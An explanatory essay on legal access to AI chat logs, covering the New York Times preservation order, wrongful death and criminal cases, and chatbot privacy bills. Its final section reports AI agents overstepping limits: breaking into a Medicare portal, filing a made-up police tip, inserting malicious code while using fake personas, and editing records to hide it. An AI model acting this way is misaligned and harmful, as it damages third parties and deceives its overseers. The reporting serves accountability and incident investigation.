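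Rwanda's population register had more successive holders. Belgian colonial officials used it in the 1930s to fix people's identities as Hutu or Tutsi. Seltzer and Anderson trace how the register continued when Belgium switched its support from the Tutsi to the Hutu, and after independence in 1962. In 1994 the organisers of the genocide used it to plan and carry out killings.

Governments can also break promises of confidentiality without a change of regime. US law required the Census Bureau to keep data on individuals confidential, but Congress set this protection aside in both world wars. In early 1942, before the law changed, the bureau's director indicated that he would help the military check confidential information on Japanese Americans. The bureau supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, which was useful enough for rounding people up. Seltzer and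 Anderson documented in 2007 that the bureau also gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area in 1943.

The surest protection Seltzer and Anderson identify is not to collect or keep data that links a person to a vulnerable group. But they note that people can't always predict which facts a persecutor will care about, since some regimes have targeted city dwellers or the educated. They also note that some minorities want the state to record ethnicity because it helps them prove discrimination. Deleting everything would leave those minorities with less evidence of how the state treats them.

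Dividing the data between custodians may help, but only if no single authority can command them all. The Dutch government later kept its population register decentralised as a safeguard, although in 1941 the German police had obtained their lists from hundreds of separate municipalities by ordering each one to comply. A new government would have found it much harder to undo the separation used in one survey Seltzer and Anderson describe. Researchers stored answers and identities in separate files and kept the file linking them in a foreign country, where domestic courts could not demand it.

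AI chats are harder to make safe than a population register because they have no religion column to remove. A user may reveal her faith by asking about fasting while pregnant, or her politics by asking for help with a leaflet. Sorting millions of such conversations would once have taken many clerks, but a language model can now do it. The Dutch authority's objection to full-text search applies here too, because the harm a record can do depends partly on how easily others can search it. A provider may sincerely promise to keep chats private or delete them after thirty days, but a new owner, a new government or a court can change what happens to any that still exist.

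## New York Times v. OpenAI: a court orders every chat kept

OpenAI had told ChatGPT users that it would remove deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in New York, ordered the company to keep them, because newspapers suing OpenAI thought the conversations might contain evidence. Almost none of the users had any connection to the lawsuit.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It alleges that OpenAI copied millions of Times articles to train its models, and that ChatGPT reproduces some of them for users. Other publishers and a group of authors brought similar cases, which the court combined. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The training data can show what OpenAI copied, but the chat logs are the best evidence of what ChatGPT gave its users.

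### How a legal hold works

Under US law, a company must stop routinely deleting records once it knows, or should know, that they may matter in a lawsuit, even if no judge has ordered it to. Both sides in this case rely on a 2003 ruling, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) cite its rule that a company must suspend its deletion policy. In a May 2025 brief, OpenAI (2025) cited the ruling's statement that a company need not keep "every e-mail or electronic document".

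Courts expect companies to take reasonable steps to preserve evidence, in proportion to what is at stake. If a company loses evidence it should have kept, and this harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume the missing records were unfavourable to the company.

A hold overrides a deletion policy because the policy is only the company's own rule. If a promise to customers could cancel the duty to preserve evidence, any company could lawfully destroy evidence by first promising to delete it. OpenAI's policy already made an exception for records that the law required it to keep. A hold only requires the company to keep the records. To read them, the other side must request them in discovery, the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other, and the company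 can object.

### From refusal to order

The Times asked OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI replied the next month that it would not keep all chats indefinitely, and it says the Times did not object until December. Wang (2025) explained in *Order* that in January 2025 she had refused the publishers' request for "wholesale preservation" but had asked whether OpenAI could separate out some of the data.

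The publishers renewed their request in May. On May 13 Wang told the company to save every output log that it was due to delete from then on, and to store those logs separately. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI said the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-data-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

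OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, but she declined within days because she thought it was too early to weigh the order's burden against its benefits. Spark Innovations, a company that used ChatGPT, tried to join the case to protect its trade secrets. OpenAI also appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, but the order stayed in force until the two sides negotiated an end to it.

On October 9 Wang approved their agreement, which ended the general duty as of September 26. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan set out its exceptions in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving chats from certain accounts, which the agreement identified by internet domain.

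OpenAI said that month that it would store the remaining data, from April to September 2025, in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access. The data probably starts in April because chats that users deleted then were still within their 30-day retention period when the order arrived.

### Evidence or speculation

The publishers argued for saving deleted chats because these might differ from the rest. Someone who uses ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall has a reason to delete the conversation. If many people did so, the remaining chats would show less copying than took place.

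OpenAI called this speculation. It said the publishers had found no outside user who had obtained their articles this way, and that they had produced their own examples by manipulating the prompts, in some cases with threats of "thermonuclear war". The publishers themselves estimated that at most 0.006% of chats were relevant. The order also affected people who had used ChatGPT to write wedding vows or plan a household budget and then deleted the result. OpenAI also pointed out that when the Times became its customer in 2023, their agreement barred OpenAI from retaining some of the newspaper's own chats.

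The publishers' suspicion was reasonable, but nobody could test it without saving at least some deleted chats. OpenAI in effect conceded this when it offered two anonymised random samples, one of the chats it ordinarily kept and another that also included chats due for deletion. It also offered to preserve chats from any account the publishers could link to copying. The publishers rejected the proposal, but the October agreement, with its list of domains, was fairly close to the part about accounts. By then, OpenAI had spent more than four months under an order to save everyone's deleted chats.

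### European deletion rights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, unless the data is needed for legal claims. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) were unimpressed by OpenAI's privacy arguments, and the article notes that even the GDPR lets companies share data in response to legal demands. That supports handing over a particular relevant chat more than it supports storing millions of irrelevant ones. The GDPR also limits the effect of foreign court orders not based on an international agreement.

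OpenAI told Wang that the order made it harder to comply with privacy laws around the world, but it told users that it was taking steps to obey. A chat that a user in Paris deleted from her account that summer could therefore remain on OpenAI's servers. The October agreement freed OpenAI from keeping chats like hers, but it did not settle whether storing them had been lawful in Europe. It also did not free OpenAI from keeping an equally private chat that a user in Ohio had deleted the same week.

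### The 20 million chats

The second dispute concerned the tens of billions of chats that OpenAI kept in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI compresses old chats for storage and must decompress them to search their text, so the two sides agreed to study a sample but argued about its size. The publishers and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats would be relevant, which implies the following numbers.

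| Proposal in 2025 | Chats in the sample | Relevant chats expected |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers, May | 1.4 billion | 14,000 to 84,000 |
| Publishers, July | 120 million | 1,200 to 7,200 |
| Agreed size | 20 million | 200 to 1,200 |

In August the publishers chose the chats from a list of metadata, and OpenAI began removing names, contact details and other identifiers. In October the publishers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI refused, saying it had agreed only to create a sample that the parties could search for relevant chats.

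OpenAI's alternative, described in a December brief (OpenAI, 2025), was to search the 20 million chats for agreed terms and for runs of words that matched the publishers' articles, and to hand over the matches. Software classifiers would label the remaining chats by type of use, so the publishers could count each type without reading the text. OpenAI warned that its de-identification left in private details, such as a medical history or a trading strategy, from which people can sometimes be recognised. It also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chat logs.

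The publishers wanted to study all the chats because both sides' arguments depended on how people generally used ChatGPT. They needed to know, for instance, how often people asked about news and how often the answers copied an article. In a letter to Wang, News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext". Under OpenAI's plan, the publishers would also have had to trust their opponent to run the searches and the classifiers. They were right to object, since a company accused of copying should not be the only one able to look for the copies.

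Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample in November, and Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), they reasoned that chats unrelated to the publishers' work could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. They also found that three safeguards were enough to protect users: the cut from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the de-identification, and an existing order restricting how the parties could use each other's evidence.

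OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court stopped the wholesale disclosure of wiretapped calls involving hundreds of innocent people. Stein thought those people had a much stronger privacy interest, because investigators had recorded them secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. He also found no case law requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

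His distinction is fair for chats that people had left in their accounts, but would be much less convincing for deleted ones. Those users had also typed their words voluntarily, but had then deleted them, relying on OpenAI's promise. The safeguards made public exposure unlikely, but the other side's lawyers and experts could still read what strangers had written about their health or marriages. A neutral, court-appointed expert could have run the searches and counts without giving either side control, though this would have cost more and taken longer.

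### After the ruling

OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied with the order, using access controls meant to prevent the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats. But the publishers say the first version of the chats, which OpenAI delivered in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per chat. Wang called it "unusable" at a hearing in January. OpenAI supplied a more readable version on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

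In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chat logs, from before it introduced a filter to block the copying of books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers say OpenAI had de-identified 78 million of them by June 2023.

In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI by barring it from relying on the sample of 20 million chats and instructing the jury that the logs show substantial copying. Their motion makes two accusations about retention. First, they say OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. More than a million chats chosen for the sample disappeared and OpenAI replaced them with others, in addition to about 731,000 that it replaced because of a processing error. Wang had said in February that there was an issue about "how and whether my May 13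 order was complied with".

Second, the publishers say OpenAI misled the court about its ability to search its logs. By their account, they asked early in the case for an order requiring OpenAI to search each month's logs for their articles before deleting or compressing the logs, and OpenAI replied that it had no tool that could do this. The publishers now say OpenAI had been running similar searches since before the lawsuit.

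OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In August it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). In its 2025 brief, OpenAI had said it could search the last 30 days of chats for a few sentences at a time, but could not search the compressed archive that way. The wider case was also unresolved at the start of November 2026, when the parties were still waiting for a ruling on fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

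### What the deleted chats added

A random sample of 20 million chats is large enough to measure very rare copying. If the true rate were 0.001%, the sample would contain about 200 relevant chats, and the estimate would usually fall within 14% of that rate. The statisticians in Guatemala struggled to measure rare events because they had only about 18,000 documents. Storing billions more chats would narrow the margin of error, but probably not by enough to affect a verdict.

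The bias that missing chats could introduce is a bigger problem than the smaller sample. Suppose the million chats missing from the sample had contained copied articles at ten times the ordinary rate. They would have added about 100 relevant chats, while a million ordinary chats would have added about 10. So the publishers had good reason to want some deleted chats saved, but a random selection would have been enough to test whether deleted chats differed from the rest. OpenAI could have set aside one in every thousand chats due for deletion, de-identified them, and deleted the others on schedule.

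Only a complete archive can identify every article that ChatGPT reproduced, which could matter because the publishers want damages for each article. But the deleted chats were an odd place to look, because the hold saved chats from April 2025 onwards, whereas the 120 million chats that the publishers requested in July 2025 dated from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would not hand over the saved chats to anyone "at this time". The publishers' motion describes a court-ordered sampling of the deletions, for which OpenAI searched an extended store of recent chats. The results are blacked out in the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether the deleted chats were different. No public evidence shows that the mass retention has proved anything a sample could not have.

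### A hold built for one lawsuit

The order was broad partly because it came late. OpenAI said it had no way to pick out the relevant chats before they were deleted, and every month of argument meant more lost evidence. In its May 2025 brief, OpenAI said it had begun to save some ChatGPT data but would need months of engineering to do the same for every product. If the publishers are right about the later deletions, the order broke OpenAI's promise to its users without fully securing the evidence. A company that could already preserve a random sample, or the records of particular accounts, would give a judge less reason to demand everything.

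Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the order by calling for an "AI privilege", like the confidentiality between a client and a lawyer. Such a privilege might have stopped the publishers from reading the chats, but OpenAI might still have had to keep them, because a legal hold normally applies to privileged documents too.

The hold was also poorly suited to wider accountability. Wang designed it to preserve evidence of copying, so it did not distinguish people exercising power from people confiding in a chatbot. It covered some institutions, as API customers. But a benefits office using ChatGPT Enterprise could continue deleting its chats under its own settings, while OpenAI had to store a claimant's deleted questions about her illness.

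## Chat logs in injury suits and criminal cases

Some cases, unlike the New York Times lawsuit, centre on the person who typed the chats. Bereaved families have used chat logs to argue that a chatbot contributed to a death, and police and opposing lawyers have used them against the people who wrote them.

### The Raine family's evidence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, searched his phone for an explanation, expecting to find it in text messages or social media, according to The Shortcut's *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death*. They found months of conversations with ChatGPT about ending his life. CafeMom's *Parent Sue OpenAI After Teen Son Dies by Suicide* (2025) quotes their lawyer, Jay Edelson, saying they learned of the chatbot's role "only by chance". They could read the chats without OpenAI's help because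 they could get into the phone and the conversations were still there.

The parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), a legal group that helped bring the suit, summarises their account of the chats. Adam first used ChatGPT for homework, then confided his anxiety, and eventually discussed suicide. The parents allege that ChatGPT told him he did not owe them his survival and gave him practical instructions on the night he died. They need the whole history to show this progression, since a single alarming answer could be an isolated fault.

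They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, Fortune (2025) reported. According to Tech Policy Press, the complaint alleges that the systems tracked 213 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT brought it up 1,275 times, about six times as often. Adam's phone shows his private conversations with ChatGPT, but a court also needs records of OpenAI's own conduct: its risk scores, the time of each one, and any action that staff took.

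OpenAI relies on the same log. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that a "full reading" showed ChatGPT had not caused the death, and that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. A jury would need the complete history to weigh these arguments, because each side could pick out messages that supported its own account.

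### Who inherits a chat

In *First Amended Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025), the Raines sue both for themselves and as Adam's "successors-in-interest". Their wrongful death claim is for their own loss, while their survival claim is one that Adam could have brought himself and that passed to them when he died. Inheriting a claim doesn't automatically give a family the password to an account, though it would be logical for the right to see his chats to pass to them too.

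Chat logs became a subject of dispute after Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, Fortune (2025) reported. Much of what the public knows about the chats comes from hours of video that Soelberg had posted online. The chats in those videos do not show him discussing a plan to kill her, so the rest could help either side.

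The estate says that OpenAI is withholding the full chat history and citing a separate confidentiality agreement, according to Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the lawsuit. It declined to address the accusation about the logs or explain why it had not shared them, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, which cited Ars Technica.

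Adams was the victim and the private chats were her son's, so OpenAI could reasonably hesitate to give them to her estate. But a company being sued should not be the only party that can read the evidence, and OpenAI relied on a "full reading" in the Raine case, which makes its refusal here look selective. The estate can ask the court to order disclosure, but a family still deciding whether to sue cannot.

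Ars Technica found that OpenAI had no clear policy on what happens to a user's data after death. According to the blog veda.ng, Google lets users choose in advance to share data such as their email with someone after they die, and Facebook lets a chosen contact manage parts of a dead user's profile but not read private messages. OpenAI offers no such choice. Letting users choose in advance respects their wishes, but few 16-year-olds would think to do so.

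### Chats used against the people who wrote them

The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

A teenager identified in court records as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms had contributed to social media addiction and harmed his mental health. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a possible million-dollar settlement. The remark could make the suit look like an attempt to get money, though it is weak evidence of whether the platforms had harmed him. He settled with three of the companies by late July 2026 and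 dropped the case against Meta. One of his lawyers said the chats had not affected the outcome, but the episode could discourage other injured teenagers from suing.

In Florida, by contrast, chat records helped protect someone. OpenAI told the FBI that a user, Darren Zhou, had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Local police identified her and found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. They said the chats made the threats more credible. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation.

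Anyone who consults a chatbot about a criminal charge may be creating evidence for the prosecution. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case in New York, the defendant had used Anthropic's Claude to work out his defence after learning he was under investigation. FBI agents found the resulting documents when they searched his home. He argued that the documents were privileged, meaning that prosecutors could not use them. One of his reasons was that he had later sent them to his lawyers.

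In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff rejected Heppner's claim that his chats with Claude were protected. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer, and Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff also found that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose data to third parties, including government authorities. A separate rule protects material prepared for litigation, but it did not apply because Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use Claude. Rakoff left open whether the result would differ if a lawyer had told a client to use the tool.

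The point about lawyers is hard to dispute, but the one about confidentiality is weaker, because an email to a lawyer can be privileged even though email companies also reserve the right to obey legal demands. In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented woman hand over her ChatGPT material, reasoning that the chatbot was a tool and that using it did not disclose her work to an opponent. Protection may therefore depend on the court and on whether the person has a lawyer.

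Governments still request relatively little data from AI companies. TechSpot reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, more than four times as many as in the same period of 2024 but a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The figure excludes chats that police find on a suspect's own device, as in Heppner's case, and those that opponents obtain in civil suits. A limit on what providers keep would not affect copies on a phone or laptop.

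### The warning before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Most of the victims were at the local secondary school. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days in June 2025, and that about a dozen employees had discussed what to do. Some wanted to alert the Canadian police, but OpenAI decided not to because it judged that the chats did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

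OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the shooting. According to the British Columbia government, company representatives met a provincial official the next day about opening an office in Canada and did not mention the account.

In late February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for reporting users, who no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported. The company said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. It also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and, after finding that she had opened a second account, better detection of banned users who return. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April, and families of victims have sued.

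A longer retention period would not have helped, because OpenAI had the record and its staff had read it. Police had taken guns from the family's home and later returned them, so a report might have given officers a reason to check again, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the shooting.

Many people write about violence because they are angry, frightened or working on a novel, and the looser criteria may lead OpenAI to send more of their chats to the police. OpenAI has not said how often it reports users, so outsiders cannot compare the threats it catches with its false alarms. At a minimum, it should record each decision to report or not, with the reasons and the names of those who decided. This record would document how the company uses its power, and the company could keep most of it after deleting the chats.

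### The People-First Chatbot bills

*Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists rules on collecting, storing, sharing and deleting user data among six common types of provision in US chatbot bills. Some of the most detailed rules are in a model bill that the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the children's advocacy group Fairplay offered to legislators in January 2026. That bill, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), set a ten-year limit on keeping chats, which Winters and colleagues cut to five years in June. Representative Valerie Foushee's federal version, the *People-First Chatbot Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed in July. New Jersey's Assembly is considering its own version, A5607, and *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026) reproduces its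 official statement.

| Clause | Model bill, January 2026 | Model bill, June 2026 | Federal bill, July 2026 | New Jersey A5607 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest retention, unless the law requires more | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| What users can obtain | Their chat logs | Their chat logs and personal data | Their chat logs | Their chat logs |
| Deletion on request | No | No | Chat logs and personal data | Not in the official statement |
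| What a government needs to compel access | Wiretap warrant | Wiretap warrant | Wiretap warrant | Not in the official statement |

All the retention limits are maximums, so a provider could delete a chat the next day and still comply. The limits would also force providers to delete chats that users want to keep. ChatGPT and Claude now store an individual's chats until the user deletes them, but the federal bill would require their providers to delete those chats after five years, unless another law required them to be kept.

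**Access.** Users could download their chats in a form that both people and software can read, and a provider could not punish them for doing so. This resembles the right Martín Almada used in Paraguay, but covers a company's records. The right belongs to the "user", and the federal bill doesn't mention heirs. The bill defines a chat log as containing the inputs and outputs, so it is unclear whether a family like the Raines could use this clause to obtain internal safety scores or staff notes.

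**Government access.** The federal bill would give people's confidences strong protection against government searches by requiring a warrant under the wiretap law. An ordinary search warrant requires probable cause, which means good reason to believe that a search will find evidence of a crime. For a wiretap warrant, a judge must also find that normal investigative methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous, and the suspected crime must be on a list of offences.

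This clause only restricts what a government may "compel", although the model bill's list of highlights says it stops companies from giving police access to chats without a warrant. OpenAI could still volunteer a user's chats, as it did in Zhou's case. The federal bill also doesn't define "Government entity". If the term includes a court hearing a civil case, a family might be unable to obtain logs from the company it is suing. If it doesn't, the bill would not prevent another order like the one in the New York Times case. A benefits tribunal would face a similar problem if it needed a provider's copy of an official's chats, because it could not get a wiretap warrant for a disputed claim.

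Providers could not sell chats, use them to target advertising, or train models on an adult's chats without consent. They could still scan chats for user safety. The federal bill would also forbid providers to describe chats as confidential. After *Heppner*, that would at least stop companies from falsely assuring users that their chats are private.

Under the federal bill, a user injured by a chatbot could recover damages even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. This clause covers only users, so Suzanne Adams's estate would have to rely on other laws, which the bill leaves in place.

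### New Jersey's two-year limit

A5607 passed the Assembly's public safety committee on October 19, 2026, by five votes to one, with one abstention. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill was before the appropriations committee by mid-November. It must still pass the full Assembly and the Senate, and the governor must sign it. One member who voted for it admitted to "certain reservations", and Pizarro reports that its geographic scope remained unclear.

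EPIC supports the bill for its limits on how companies use personal data and for its liability rules. Reclaim the Net's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* questions the bill's effect on privacy. The liability rules do give grounds for concern, because a company that must pay for injuries even when it has been careful has a strong incentive to monitor more conversations. The bill would also require monthly checks for risks to users. The two-year limit restricts how much old material a company can accumulate, but not how closely it reads new chats.

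The limit could also lead providers to delete evidence that an injured child needs. New Jersey normally gives people two years to sue for a personal injury, but a child's two years generally start at 18. A 13-year-old injured in 2026 could therefore sue until 2033, while the provider would normally have to delete the chats by 2028. The exception for records that the law requires companies to keep would probably cover a legal hold, but a hold starts only when the company can expect a dispute.

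### When deletion comes before discovery

The federal bill's right to deletion would apply even sooner. If Adam Raine had deleted his chats on the day he died, OpenAI would have removed them under its normal schedule by May 11, 2025, more than three months before his parents sued and two days before the preservation order in the New York Times case. His parents might never have learned that there was anything to preserve. The federal bill would give people two years to sue from when they could have discovered a violation, but that is of limited use if the evidence has been deleted.

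Someone other than the user may also need the evidence. A man planning to hurt his ex-girlfriend could delete the chats in which he discussed it. The federal bill's retention limit has an exception for records that other laws require, but its deletion clause has no exception, even for a legal hold. A court might well find that a hold still applies, but Congress should make that explicit in the bill.

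The case for deletion is still strong. A woman living with a violent partner may need to erase a conversation about leaving before he sees it. An adult may not want a company to keep what he confided to a chatbot at 15. Some teenagers might not ask for help if they knew their parents could read the conversation after their death. Keeping every deleted chat as possible evidence for a small number of injury suits would expose all of these people.

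Anthropic and OpenAI already reserve the right to keep some flagged chats longer than others. These exceptions mainly serve the companies, which can use the records to enforce their rules or defend themselves. A user's family may not know the records exist. A better rule would let users hide and delete a chat immediately, but require the provider to keep a sealed copy if its own systems had detected a serious risk to someone's life. The user, the user's heirs or an injured third party could ask a court to unseal the copy for a claim about that injury. The law should forbid using it for anything else, much as Germany forbids using Stasi surveillance records against the people the Stasi watched.

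This would still leave companies holding some of their users' most sensitive chats, including many flagged by mistake. The sealed copies should therefore expire when the time limit for a claim does, which for a child could mean keeping them for years. This approach would also miss any danger the software failed to detect. If the user had deleted such a chat, the family would have to rely on whatever remained on the phone.

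## AI agents that exceeded their instructions: what the logs showed

The chat logs in those lawsuits and prosecutions mainly recorded what people said, but an AI agent's activity log also records what the software did to other people's computers. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents had acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. The incidents happened during training, testing or internal use, so the organisation that ran the agent also held the log. Outsiders have therefore had to rely largely on that organisation's account.

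### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

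OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old records. In July it had learned that another of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI noticed that hack only well after the threat was over, according to sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. It then reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12.

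On September 10 OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email the next afternoon and confirmed the security flaw on September 15. The government made the matter public on September 24, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

OpenAI said the agent had made the server run commands sent through its public interface, read parts of its program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It also said it had found "no evidence" that the agent had accessed patient-level records or deleted data. A complete log of the agent's tool calls would be good evidence for that claim, because it should contain every command the agent sent. But OpenAI was interpreting its own log, and although Services Australia's tests confirmed that someone could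 break in that way, they did not show what the agent took. OpenAI did offer the agency "supporting evidence".

OpenAI could not yet say how many other sites its agents had entered. By the time it apologised on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it had named four Australian agencies. The next day it discovered that its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government site in June, including unpublished historical bushfire data. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026) reports that this was the sixth Australian government site to receive a notice.

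### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a police tip form, which Claude used to say that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" nearby. The page contained no description of the killer, so the page and the message together show that Claude made this up.

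An agent's instructions are evidence just as important as the record of its actions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred Claude from opening or logging into accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive. They did not forbid it to submit forms. Anthropic therefore bears some responsibility for that gap, as well as for the model's behaviour.

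The Philadelphia police also had a record, which dated the tip to July 18 and showed that it had been marked as spam and never passed on for investigation. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7 and published its findings two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

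Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the affected websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason to withhold them, but without them outsiders cannot check Anthropic's conclusion that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact".

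### The UK test

AISI tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. In July it ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off. In ten of these runs, agents also acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

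On the morning of July 28, AISI's network monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI then searched the transcripts with software, had experts read them, and disclosed the incident on August 4. AISI discovered the incident quickly partly because the agent happened to use Tor. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

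The transcripts were especially valuable because the public record was misleading. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. According to Willison (2026), AISI's technical report sets the agent's posts beside summaries of its reasoning. In one summary, the agent planned to delay a comment from a second account "so it reads as independent feedback". Tool calls could show that one agent ran both accounts, but the reasoning is better evidence that the agent meant to deceive.

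AISI still could not determine when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed the people were part of a fictional test. The reasoning text may not settle this, because it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision. The log of a single run could also be misleading, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents followed them. An investigator looking at a later run would need the earlier log to learn where the accounts had come from.

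### What to report and what to keep

In August 2025, a year before these disclosures, Ezell and colleagues proposed a framework for investigating such incidents. It sorts causes into three groups. System factors, such as training and the system prompt, affect an agent in every task. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an unclear instruction, a faulty tool or a malicious webpage. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. The framework also separates what should go into an incident report from the fuller records that developers and deployers should keep for investigators.

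| Kind of record | What to report | What else to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that contain nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation | The exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and settings that are safe to share | Details of training, testing and safeguards, and a list of changes in each version |
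| Information about tools | Each tool's name and version, what it let the agent do, and what access it required | What the agent did or tried to do with the tool, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

Investigators need the second and third rows because a complete transcript can still leave out the cause. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without breaking the rules. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, in another set of incidents Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The transcripts would contain Anthropic's statement, but investigators would need a record of the network settings to know it was false.

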